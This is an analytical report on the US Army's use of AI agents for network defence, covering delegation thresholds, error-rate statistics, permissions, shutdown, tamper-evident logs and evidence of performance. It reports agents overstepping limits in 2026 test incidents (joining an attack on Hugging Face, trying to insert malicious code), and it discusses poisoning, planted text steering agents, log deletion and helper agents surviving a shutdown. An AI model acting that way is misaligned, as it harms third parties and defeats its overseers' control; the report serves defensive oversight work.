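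The Army has therefore started paying for automatic responses before deciding which ones to allow. That is reasonable for a small pilot, because the Army can leave a function switched off. But once the software is in place, officials could expand what it does alone just by lowering a confidence threshold.

Suppose IRON's confidence scores are accurate, so that it is right about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. If officials lowered the threshold for isolation from 95% to 90%, 50 to 100 of every 1,000 additional isolations would be wrong. A clean record on cases scored above 95% would give no direct evidence about the new cases, because IRON would never have acted on them. The governance board should treat a lower threshold as a new delegation and ask for new evidence.

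### From approved rules to automatic ones

Brian Hermann, the acquisition executive for cyber at DISA, which runs the DODIN, has proposed letting AI write response rules instead of delegating individual actions to it. He wants to automate 75% to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work. At a conference in June 2026, he said people could review and approve the rules at first, MeriTalk reports. Later, as operators became comfortable with the results, a proposed rule could take effect "right out of the gate".

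Reviewing a rule takes much less work than reviewing every action it causes. An analyst can test the rule "isolate any server that sends more than 50 gigabytes to a new address at night" against last month's logs and find that it would have isolated the logistics server during a backup. If the analyst approves the rule without that test, it could repeatedly isolate healthy servers. In Hermann's later stage, nobody has to read the rule before it takes effect. He conceded that the rules would probably not be perfect.

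He also said that the department was not ready to let AI make such decisions at scale. It would first need confidence that the decisions "could be accredited" and that adversaries had not hijacked the AI. Accrediting the decisions would take more than an ATO, which mainly covers security. DISA would also need a way to accredit the quality of the decisions.

Hermann's other concern is poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data an AI learns from. A poisoned AI can work perfectly until it meets a pattern the attacker planted, such as a particular file name. Its clean record would help it gain the authority the attacker wants it to have. Hermann's conditions therefore include checks on where the training data came from and who could change it.

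### What a clean record proves

Suppose the governance board looks at 300 independent actions by one agent, all of them checked, and finds no harmful error. The arithmetic is the same as for the 299 test cases before fielding. For any number n of clean actions, it gives a 95% upper bound, p, on the true rate of harmful errors:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound for 300 actions is about 1%. If the agent then takes 10,000 actions a day without supervision, as many as 100 of them could be harmful.

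| Checked actions with no harmful error | Upper bound on the true rate | Possible harmful actions at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the upper bound. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to get a single estimate, gives 1 in 302 after 300 clean actions, which is still about 33 harmful actions a day.

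To bring the bound down to one harmful action a day, people would have to check 30,000 actions and find nothing wrong. At ten minutes each, long enough to ring an administrator, the checks would take 5,000 hours. Ten analysts working on them six hours a day would need about 83 days. Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026) reports that Eubank told the August conference the network would be different in 90 days. On that timetable, the analysts would finish the record about a week before it went out of date.

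Army Cyber Command has not published a count of this kind. Eubank said in October that none of its agents "have strayed to this point", but he did not say how many actions the agents had taken or how many of those actions had been checked by people. "Strayed" also seems to refer to agents that go beyond their limits. An agent with permission to isolate servers could stay within its limits and still cut off the healthy logistics server, along with the unit's supplies.

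Even a published count could mislead the board. If an agent blocks 300 addresses during 20 attacks, and is usually right or wrong about an attack as a whole, the board has closer to 20 observations than 300. With 20, the upper bound on the rate of harmful errors is about 14%. Also, if automation bias leads the checkers to overlook half of the harmful errors, 300 apparently clean actions are compatible with a true rate of 2%, or 200 harmful actions a day.

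The board also has to count each type of action separately. If an agent has taken 300 correct actions, but only five were server isolations and the rest were address blocks, the upper bound on its error rate for isolations is still about 45%. That is too high to let it act alone on the logistics server.

When a command tests many agents, a board that promotes every agent with a clean record may promote some that were only lucky. If 17 agents each had a true harmful-error rate of 1%, there would be about a 57% chance that at least one would complete 300 actions without a harmful error. The board could require a second run of 300 actions before promotion. An agent with a 1% error rate would fail that run about 95% of the time.

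### When the task, the model or the adversary changes

Every promotion changes the agent's task, so its past record never quite matches the new work. Removing the analyst's approval is a large change, because the analyst has been preventing some of the agent's mistakes. The board should therefore count the proposals that analysts refused, as well as the actions that went ahead. Networks can also differ. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* reports that the April exercise dealt with the weaknesses that old systems and uneven modernisation create. An agent with a good record on a modern office network may do badly on a twenty-year-old logistics system.

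Eubank compares the agents to new human operators. The comparison supports starting them on basic work, but it is a weaker reason to trust their track records. Retraining changes the model and can make it worse at something it used to do well, whereas a person who learns to recognise a backup doesn't usually forget how to recognise an intruder. The team therefore has to repeat at least some of the checks each time the task force retrains an agent, as it would after replacing the model. Many copies of an agent can also make the same mistake at once, while a person makes a mistake in one place at a time.

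Task Force Lexington can probably choose when its models change because it has deliberately avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost. A SOC that rents a model from a supplier may not have that choice. The Army is also paying for a prototype called GUARD to detect unpredictable AI behaviour, according to DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems* (2026). A tool like that might detect a retrained agent suddenly isolating ten times as many servers, but a single wrong isolation would be much harder to spot because it looks like a correct one.

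The 3/n calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and adversaries are the biggest problem for that assumption. An enemy who wants to stop the unit's supplies could make harmless activity look like an intrusion, so that the agent isolates the logistics server without the enemy having to take it over. They could also wait until the agent has more authority before attacking it. Eubank said in April that the Army was in the "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend its own AI, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned in August that vulnerable agents would give adversaries another way in.

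The command could test for this before it promotes an agent. Its existing red team of agents, which plays the attacker, could try to provoke wrong isolations. Pugh also plans automated "purple teaming", in which simulated attackers and defenders work together to find weaknesses. Passing these tests would usefully show that an agent can withstand the tricks its testers thought of, but it would not guarantee that the agent could withstand a state's best operators.

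Eubank has described how agents gain authority, but the command has published no rule for taking it away. A sensible rule would return an agent to an earlier stage after a harmful error, or after a major change in its task, model or network, until it built a new record. For common actions such as blocking an address, the agent might regain its authority within days. Isolating a server that troops depend on is much rarer. If a SOC did so ten times a year, collecting 300 real cases would take 30 years, so most of the evidence for letting an agent do it alone would have to come from exercises.

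## Limits on permissions, shutdown and activity records

A command that takes authority away from an agent has to change what the agent's account can do on the network. Other software, such as a firewall or the service that checks logins, then blocks actions the account is no longer allowed to take, whatever the agent has concluded. Telling the agent to stop isolating servers is a weaker measure, because a language model can misread or lose an instruction.

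Two sets of government guidance from 2026 cover these limits in detail, though commanders do not have to follow either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the other Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, issued interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

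The NCSC warns that an agent may take its instructions too literally or lose important ones when its software compresses earlier text during a long task. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC therefore tells organisations to back up written instructions with technical and operational controls.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. An agent that investigates the two o'clock login has to read logs from the logistics server, the login service and the firewall. It doesn't have to read the unit's ammunition requests or change anything on the server. A separate agent could hold the permission to isolate machines. An intruder who steered the first agent with planted text could then make it write a false report but not disconnect the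 server. The false report might still mislead the second agent, so separating the permissions helps only if that agent or a person checks the report against the logs.

An analyst's account already has the access an agent needs, but if the agent uses it, the log will attribute the agent's actions, such as isolating a server, to the analyst. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that he would not give an agent his privileges. Deciding what an agent's own account may access is harder, because nobody knows in advance which records an investigation will need. A reasonable compromise is broad permission to read and narrow permission to change things, although broad read access makes the agent's account more valuable to a thief.

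Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. A credential is whatever proves an account's identity to another system, such as a password or a digital token. If a thief steals a 90-day credential at a random moment, it will work for another 45 days on average, while a ten-minute one will work for five minutes. For high-impact actions, ASD's ACSC recommends "just-in-time" credentials, which a separate service issues only when the agent needs them. To isolate the logistics server, the agent would have to request a credential for that server and that action. The service could refuse, or pass the request to the analyst. These measures do not correct a wrong decision, because an agent that mistakes a backup for data theft needs a valid credential for only a few seconds to act on that mistake.

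An allow list names the actions an agent may take, and the system refuses all others. For the logistics server, the list could include blocking one outside address but leave out isolating the server. If the agent blocks the address the server is sending data to, the copying stops and the unit's requests still arrive. If the transfer was a backup, the backup fails and someone runs it again later. An intruder could still alter requests or try another address, but the analyst gains time to ring the administrator. Blocking one address may be a better default than isolation for most servers that troops depend on.

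A command can also keep a list of protected machines, which the agent may not isolate without a person's approval. The list has to include the machines that a protected server depends on. If it includes the logistics server but not the login service, the agent could isolate the login service, and supply requests would stop because soldiers couldn't sign in to the logistics server. On an old network, nobody may know all of these dependencies. The list is also useful to an enemy, who would prefer to hide on machines that the agent can't isolate by itself. Defenders should therefore keep the list secret and watch the protected machines more closely.

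Caps limit how many systems a decision can affect. The Five Eyes guidance calls the extent of possible damage the "blast radius", and recommends dividing the network into segments and interrupting tasks that run too long. A cap on how many machines an agent can isolate would be a natural addition, but it needs careful wording. A cap of three machines in any ten minutes still allows 144 in an eight-hour shift, and ten copies of the agent, each with its own cap, could isolate 30 machines in ten minutes. A safer version counts all the agents together and limits how many machines they can keep offline at once. However, this can slow the response to a real attack. If an intruder has taken over 200 machines and the cap is five, the other 195 stay connected until a person raises the cap.

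Finally, an action can be set to undo itself. Network engineers already use this method when they change a distant router, which returns to its old settings unless they confirm the change in time. The logistics server could likewise reconnect after 15 minutes unless an analyst extends the isolation. If the analyst is busy, a mistaken isolation interrupts service for 15 minutes instead of a night, but a correct one lapses and lets the intruder back in. The timer should run on the firewall, so that it works even if the agent has crashed, and the system should stop the agent from isolating the server again. Some actions cannot be undone this way, such as restarting the server, which can destroy evidence of the intrusion held in its memory.

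### When a person must approve

The Five Eyes agencies advise that a person should approve every high-impact action before an agent carries it out. Their examples are system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. Designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions require approval. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. On those criteria, isolating the logistics server would need approval, while isolating an office laptop might not.

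The agencies suggest having several agents agree before one takes an action with moderate stakes, and also getting a person's approval when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is a much weaker safeguard than it appears if they share a model. Two agents that each make a mistake in 5% of cases would both be wrong in only 0.25% of cases if their mistakes were independent. Two copies of one model would probably misread the same backup in the same way, so both would be wrong in close to 5% of cases.

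Another, far stricter sentence in the guidance says that organisations should use AI agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out the agents that the US Army is buying through Project Griffin, because isolating machines on a military network is risky and sensitive. But the NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the Pentagon. The agencies acknowledge that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence, and their rules for high-stakes actions would be pointless if nobody used agents for them. The sentence is best read as advice on where to start, but a commander who goes beyond it should be able to explain why.

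The NCSC leaves more to each organisation, letting it decide how much autonomy to allow an agent after working out what could go wrong. It still wants human oversight of higher-risk uses and named people responsible for the agent. An agent's instructions should state when it must stop and seek approval. Turner adds that organisations may want to run agents during office hours first and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. In a SOC, night-time alerts would then be among the last that an agent handled alone, although a command may want the help most at night.

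Both sets of guidance assume that an agent can stop safely when it is unsure. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. But if the agent stops, or nobody answers its request for approval, an intruder stays connected to the logistics server. The area commander and the mission owner therefore have to decide before an attack, for each important server, whether an unsure agent should stop or act.

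### The test incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI tested the cyber skills of a large group of agents. It wrongly assumed that they could not reach the internet directly and that each would work separately. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* takes these figures from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents.

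The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a smaller incident and contained it faster. Its agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so it appears to have relied on the scope of the task to limit what the agents did there. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* puts the total at 19 actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

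Neither incident gives an error rate for a military SOC. AISI ran its tests with the developers' safety filters for cyber tasks off, and OpenAI describes its agents as research systems with reduced safeguards. The tests also concerned offensive skills, while a SOC's agents would do defensive work. A secret military network has no ordinary connection to the internet, which removes one route to outside victims. A similar arrangement, in which the model runs on local machines with no external access, is at the top of the NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions.

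In other ways a SOC is more dangerous than a laboratory. A test agent has to exceed its limits to harm anyone, while the logistics agent can cut off a unit's supplies using permissions its commander gave it. The SOC's agent also reads text written by enemies who want it to fail. AISI could end its runs with little loss, but a SOC that stops its agents during an attack loses part of its defence. Anthropic reported in October that its Claude models had also taken several unintended actions outside tests, in regular use, with minimal effects.

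On 4 August, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to the recent incidents by calling for real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. He said in a statement published by the UK Defence Journal that detecting a problem after the event would not be enough. The Hugging Face case supports his point, since the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

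### The October guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA

The fullest American response came on 16 October, when NIST (the US standards institute), NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the title uses "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, because of an executive order. The voluntary guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it "may also apply" to those that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the steps for each of the guide's ten practices.

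| Stage | Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit access and network connections, use machines once only, build a fast way to stop agents |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness | Score severity, run drills, bring in outside evaluators, start only when senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network, and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
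| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from the monitors and logs, and attack the monitors in tests |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model, its environment and its logs, and have people verify key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, revoke credentials, rebuild damaged systems |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Restore clean copies, check every limit, replay the incident before restarting |
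| Report | 8. Affected parties | Warn those whose systems the agent harmed and share timelines with them |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, and share further details and near misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate |

Much of this would suit a SOC, especially replaying the incident. After an agent wrongly isolates a server, the team could replay the same backup to the corrected agent and see whether it makes the mistake again. The team should also replay backups from other servers, in case the correction works only for the first.

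The guide's definition of an incident fits a SOC less well. It covers significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If the logistics agent loses its permission to isolate servers and finds another way, that is an incident. If an intruder's planted text leads it to isolate the server, the agencies treat this as instructed, so the intruder's attack counts as the main cause. If the agent mistakes a backup for data theft and uses a permission it holds to isolate the server, it breaks no control. The older legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the guide reprints, requires harm "without lawful authority" or a breach of law or policy. An authorised but mistaken isolation may therefore fall outside both definitions, although it is one of the most likely ways for the agent to harm the unit. A SOC that adopts the guide should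 add a category for such mistakes.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an executive at the security company Mitiga makes a different criticism, that the listed layers of monitoring omit identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company has a commercial interest in security, but the point is sound, because a login service can record that the agent used an administrator's account even if the agent's own software never reports it.

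### Stopping an agent

The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug" on an agent. Ending the agent's program may not do that, so the NCSC also recommends controls that quickly cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. In a military example from an opinion article in Eurasia Review, an operator suspends an AI's authority to redirect shipments and the screen confirms the order, but another agent to which the AI had delegated work keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

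If the logistics agent starts to isolate healthy servers, the analyst first has to revoke its access. Disabling its account may not be enough, because some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether the account is still active. A token that lasts an hour could keep working for almost an hour after the analyst disables the account, which is another reason to use short-lived credentials.

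Next, the team has to end whatever the agent started, including other agents, scripts and scheduled jobs. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that every delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. Without those records, the team would have to search for the remaining processes while servers were still going offline. The team also has to find the servers the agent already isolated, since they stay offline after the agent stops.

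Someone then has to confirm the result without relying on the agent's own report. The firewall and the login service can show whether any new command has arrived. A few minutes without activity prove little if a job runs once an hour, so the team should also try the old credentials and check that every system refuses them. Homeland Security Newswire's article proposes rehearsing all this in a "stand-down drill" before agents get access to anything. It says the drill should cover agents that work as a team, because tests of one agent at a time would have missed what happened at OpenAI.

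Detection, decision, intervention and confirmation must all be completed before unacceptable harm occurs, according to Eurasia Review's article. If an agent isolates one healthy server every two minutes, and the analyst needs ten minutes to notice, three to decide and one to revoke access, seven servers are offline before the order takes effect. If the first attempt misses a helper agent and the team needs five more minutes to find out, two more servers go offline. A cap of three servers would limit the damage to three however slowly people reacted, so shutdown is a poor substitute for limits that a command sets in advance.

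The SOC must also be able to work without the AI. It needs enough skilled analysts to take over the queue, at least for the most important machines. Older playbooks can continue to block known addresses. The unit needs another way to request ammunition, such as a radio or a telephone. If nobody has practised these fallbacks, the commander may hesitate to stop a faulty agent because working without it looks worse.

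An enemy could also try to trigger the shutdown. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists a monitor that fails or shows signs of tampering among the events that call for a shutdown policy. In a SOC, an intruder could exploit such a policy to switch off the defending agents by disabling a monitor, though the policy is sensible in a laboratory. A partial stop would reduce this risk, because the agent would lose its permission to change anything but could still search logs and warn the analyst. Eurasia Review's article similarly recommends narrower permissions and a tested move to a safer mode when evidence is missing.

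All of this depends on deciding beforehand who may order an agent to be stopped. In its summary of the Five Eyes guidance, the NCSC tells organisations to make that decision before they deploy the agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent they cannot understand, monitor or contain is not ready for deployment. An analyst on the night watch should be able to withdraw the agent's permissions at once and explain the decision to the commander afterwards.

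### What the log must hold

An investigator needs more than the time and the command to find out why the agent isolated the logistics server at 02:04. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the five questions recommends evidence of who the agent was, what it was allowed to do at that moment, why the system permitted the action and what information the agent used. The October guide adds to this list actions the system refused, which can reveal an agent that repeatedly tried to exceed its limits.

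| Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Its own identity, its owner and the version of its model |
| What had it read? | The alerts, logs and messages it retrieved, with times, including any backup schedule |
| Why did the system allow the isolation? | The permissions and policy in force, and any approval by a person |
| What did it do? | Each command, its result and every refused attempt |
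| What happened to the server? | When it went offline, who reconnected it and when |

SC Media's *AI in network detection and response* illustrates what happens without such evidence. An automated system isolates part of a network at 03:14. Six hours later, reviewers can't reconstruct the reason because the system has already deleted the traffic records and the model's score. An alert from a written rule would have included the reason, but even a saved score wouldn't show why the model produced it. Keeping all network traffic for months would be expensive. A SOC could instead copy the relevant records to longer storage whenever an agent changes a system. It should do the same for a sample of cases where the agent did nothing, since auditors need those too.

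The October guide also recommends that organisations keep reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem. A trace can show that the agent never considered a backup. But a model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its decision, so investigators should check the trace against the commands and the data. ASD's ACSC recommends monitoring that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions.

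The agent must not be able to alter its activity records. An agent can damage a log without being deceptive. In one of the Five Eyes scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them because its permissions allow it. An intruder who steals an agent's credentials could do the same. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. The firewall and the login service should write their own records and send them to a store that the agent's account cannot change.

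A common technique makes tampering visible. The store calculates a short digital fingerprint for each record from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a function whose output, the fingerprint, changes unpredictably if even one character of the input changes. If someone edits the entry for 02:04, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. A person with full control of the store could recalculate all the fingerprints or cut off the end of the log, so the SOC should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system. The method shows that nobody has changed the entries since the store received them, but not whether they were true or complete when they arrived.

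Even a perfect network log does not record the harm to the unit. It can show that the server was offline from 02:04 until 05:30, but not that a convoy left without enough fuel because its request never arrived. Only the unit or the mission owner can supply that information, and the SOC has to ask for it while people still remember.

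## Measured gains and recorded failures

Armed forces have published only a few figures on how well AI defends their networks, and apparently none on how often it has disconnected a healthy machine. Most of these figures come from officials describing their own projects. Simulations, company trials and civilian outages are better documented, but they involve different systems from those soldiers use.

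To judge a claimed gain, a commander needs a baseline, the result the same people got without the AI. For a detector, the commander also needs the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events it reports as hostile. Both figures are more convincing if someone outside the project has checked them.

### Panoptic Junction's detection rate

Panoptic Junction is Army Cyber Command's AI tool for continuous monitoring. According to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, it combines threat intelligence with the records in eMASS, the platform through which the Pentagon authorises IT systems, to work out which risks matter most for each part of the network. Other AI functions then search the logs for signs of an attack. Because the authorisation records help guide this search, an out-of-date record could direct it to the wrong machines.

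*Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), by the command's chief of public affairs, gives the prototype's success rate in detecting malicious activity as 87%. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) repeats the figure. In October 2026, Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, put the rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA, which took the remark from another outlet. None of these accounts gives the number of attacks in the test, their difficulty, or how many the Army's older tools would have caught.

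The rise from 87% to 90% may not be a real improvement. If the prototype caught 87 of 100 attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 92%, so a later result of 90% might be due to chance. If the Army tested it on far more than 100 attacks, as it may have, the three-point rise would be stronger evidence of improvement, provided the later attacks were as hard to detect as the earlier ones.

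Barrett, who led the command at the time, told DefenseScoop that anything the prototype missed was either an unsuccessful attack or behaviour that "could be categorized as benign". It is reasonable to leave harmless events out of the count if someone labelled them before the test, but relabelling them afterwards raises the score without changing the tool. If testers decided afterwards that 5 of 13 missed events were benign, a score of 87 out of 100 would become 87 out of 95, or about 92%.

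The "benign" label is least reliable for the attackers Panoptic Junction is meant to find. One of its targets is "living off the land", in which an intruder uses a system's own legitimate tools and so looks like an administrator doing ordinary work. Unsuccessful attacks matter too, because they show someone is trying to get in.

The Army has not published a false-positive rate, which could affect analysts far more than the difference between 87% and 90%. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and p the share of events that are hostile. The share of alerts that are real is then:

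dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the tool examines a million events a day, of which 100 are hostile, and catches 87 of them.

| False-positive rate | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 87 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 87 | about 100 | 47% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, analysts would have to review about 116 alerts for each real attack. Raising the detection rate to 90% would add three real alerts a day, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. An agent that isolated a machine after every alert could take 100 healthy machines offline each day, even at the lowest false-positive rate in the table.

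Barrett told DefenseScoop that reducing false positives was one aim of the 12-month pilot that followed the prototype. Roman described the pilot as under way in July 2025, so a full year of results should exist by now. Pugh's 90% figure may come from the pilot, but the Army does not appear to have published anything more detailed.

### Claims about time saved

Officials have also claimed large time savings. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that Eubank said an AI agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. MeriTalk reports that Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15.

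As executive director of US Cyber Command, Morgan Adamski made the broader claim that generative AI had cut the time needed to analyse malicious traffic from days and weeks to hours and minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber Command touts AI-driven gains in cybersecurity, network monitoring*. Roman writes that AI tools took minutes instead of days to find an enemy's hidden control channels in DNS traffic, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. Brown told Garrett that NimbusAI lets one analyst "act as many", a claim that is harder to test because it contains no number.

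| Claim | Baseline | Published error or false-positive rate | Published independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic Junction detects 87% of malicious activity (Roman) | None | None | None |
| Panoptic Junction detects about 90% (Pugh) | Only the earlier 87% | None | None |
| An agent does six months' analysis in two days (Eubank) | One officer's time on an unnamed task | None | None |
| An agent cuts a workflow from 100 hours to 15 (Hetrick) | Earlier hours for an unnamed workflow | None | None |
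| AI finds hidden control channels in minutes (Roman) | An estimate of days by older methods | None | None |

Six months is about 125 working days, so Eubank's agent, at two days, would be roughly 60 times faster than the officer. But people still have to check the agent's work, and Eubank did not say whether the two days included checking. If the analysis produced 1,000 findings and each took ten minutes to check, one analyst would need 167 hours, or just over four working weeks. The whole job would then take about a month, which is still much faster than six months.

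Most of Hetrick's saving could also remain despite a fair number of errors. If one run in ten failed and someone had to spend 100 hours repeating it by hand, the average would rise from 15 hours to 25. This assumes that someone notices the failure. If the agent was searching for intruders and missed one, the damage could far outweigh the time saved.

His other example is easier to believe. For the football World Cup, his team built an agent that cut an incident-reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Staff repeat a task like that many times and anyone can time it, whereas a six-month analysis may have been done only once. But this was a reporting task and had little to do with defending a network.

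Officials also choose which results to announce. FedTech reports that Barrett said in 2025 that data from the Army's network would feed about a dozen AI projects. If the command publicises only the best three, their average will be better than that of all twelve, even if every number is accurate. Roman mentions "early setbacks" among the command's support tools but does not describe them.

The Army has ways to collect better evidence. In October 2024, the Pentagon's research agency and Army Cyber Command ran an operational test of a programme that evaluates new threat-detection technology (DARPA, 2024). In such a test, the testers can set up both the attacks and the harmless activity in advance, so they can count false alarms as well as detections.

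### Agents in simulated networks

Researchers can measure more in a simulation because they know which machines the attacker controls. In the CAGE challenges, teams compete to build software agents that defend a simulated network. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University, examined the second challenge, CAGE 2. It concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to increase that reward.

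The network in CAGE 2 had 13 computers. The defending agent received 62 pieces of information about the network and could take 158 actions, including monitoring, cleaning an infected computer and setting up decoys. The winning agent considered only 36 of those actions. It had separate neural networks for the two possible attackers, which followed simple playbooks the organisers had written by hand. Its neural networks had about 21,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in total, compared with 8.2 million in the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

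The competition showed that a small program could learn to defend a small network against familiar opponents. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues, who also interviewed 23 experts, found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use and expected one to take years. DefenseScoop reported that by August 2026 the US Army had AI agents searching the DODIN every day, though people checked their work.

The newer agents are also likely to be a different kind of software. According to DefenseScoop, Eubank was concerned about the cost of tokens, the units of text that language models process, which suggests that the Army's agents rely on such models. A CAGE score is weak evidence of how well a language model would investigate the two o'clock login.

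### Why a good simulation score may not carry over

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point say the most pressing limitation of autonomous cyber defence is the difference between training environments and working networks, which they call the "sim-to-real gap".

One cause is that popular simulators assume the agent has complete information about the network, while real defenders' information is partial, noisy and often late. On the logistics server, the outgoing transfer might appear in the logs at once, but the notice of a scheduled backup might appear 20 minutes later. An agent trained only with complete information has had no reason to learn to wait for the notice.

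Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually have a fixed number of inputs and actions. An agent built for 13 computers has no inputs or actions for a fourteenth, so the team has to change and retrain it when someone adds a server or defenders want to give it a new action. Lohn and colleagues note that agents also struggled when the attacker changed tactics or the simulated network changed slightly, and military networks are seldom identical.

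The reward may also leave out what matters to the people who use the network. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system, which it can do by switching them all off. An agent trained in a simulation that deducts nothing for downtime would likewise learn to isolate the logistics server at the slightest suspicion. The designers could add a penalty, but they would need to know what the server is worth to the unit, which changes with the unit's mission.

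Language models avoid some of these problems because they can use a new tool from a written description and take account of a note about a backup. But they add the risk that an attacker will steer them through text, and their scores depend just as heavily on how researchers set up the test. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which agents using GPT-4 exploited 87% of recently disclosed software flaws when given a description of each flaw, but performed poorly without descriptions. Current models are far more capable, but the same caution applies to Panoptic Junction's 87%, because the Army has not disclosed how many of the attacks in its test were already familiar.

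Dotterrer and colleagues also distinguish capability from reliability. In the attack simulations they reviewed, even the most capable models needed several attempts to succeed. If an agent reaches the right conclusion about an incident 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, it has a 94% chance of being right at least once in three attempts but only a 22% chance of being right all three times. A benchmark that counts the best of three attempts would score this agent at about 94%, but whether the logistics server stays connected depends on the first attempt, which is right only 60% of the time.

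### Trials with analysts

Researchers need a controlled trial, rather than a simulation of software alone, to measure how much AI helps a team of analysts. In such a trial, similar people handle the same incidents with and without the AI. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own assistant, Copilot for Security, and announced in 2024 that experienced security professionals were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with it. If "22% faster" means 22% less time, a 100-hour workflow would take about 78 hours, compared with the 15 hours that Hetrick reported.

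The trial's result is weaker evidence than an independent trial on a working watch would be, because Microsoft sells the product and the participants worked on prepared tasks. The assistant is also old, and newer ones may save more time. But the trial measured accuracy as well as speed, which the Army's published claims do not. It also averaged results across its tasks, while Hetrick described a single workflow that had gone well.

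No comparable trial in a military SOC appears to be public. The experiments on human reviewers, including the one with West Point cadets, tested whether people accept bad advice and did not measure a SOC's overall performance. A command could run its own trial by giving staff the AI on randomly chosen shifts, then comparing how long staff take to stop real intrusions with and without it, how many they miss and how many healthy machines are isolated.

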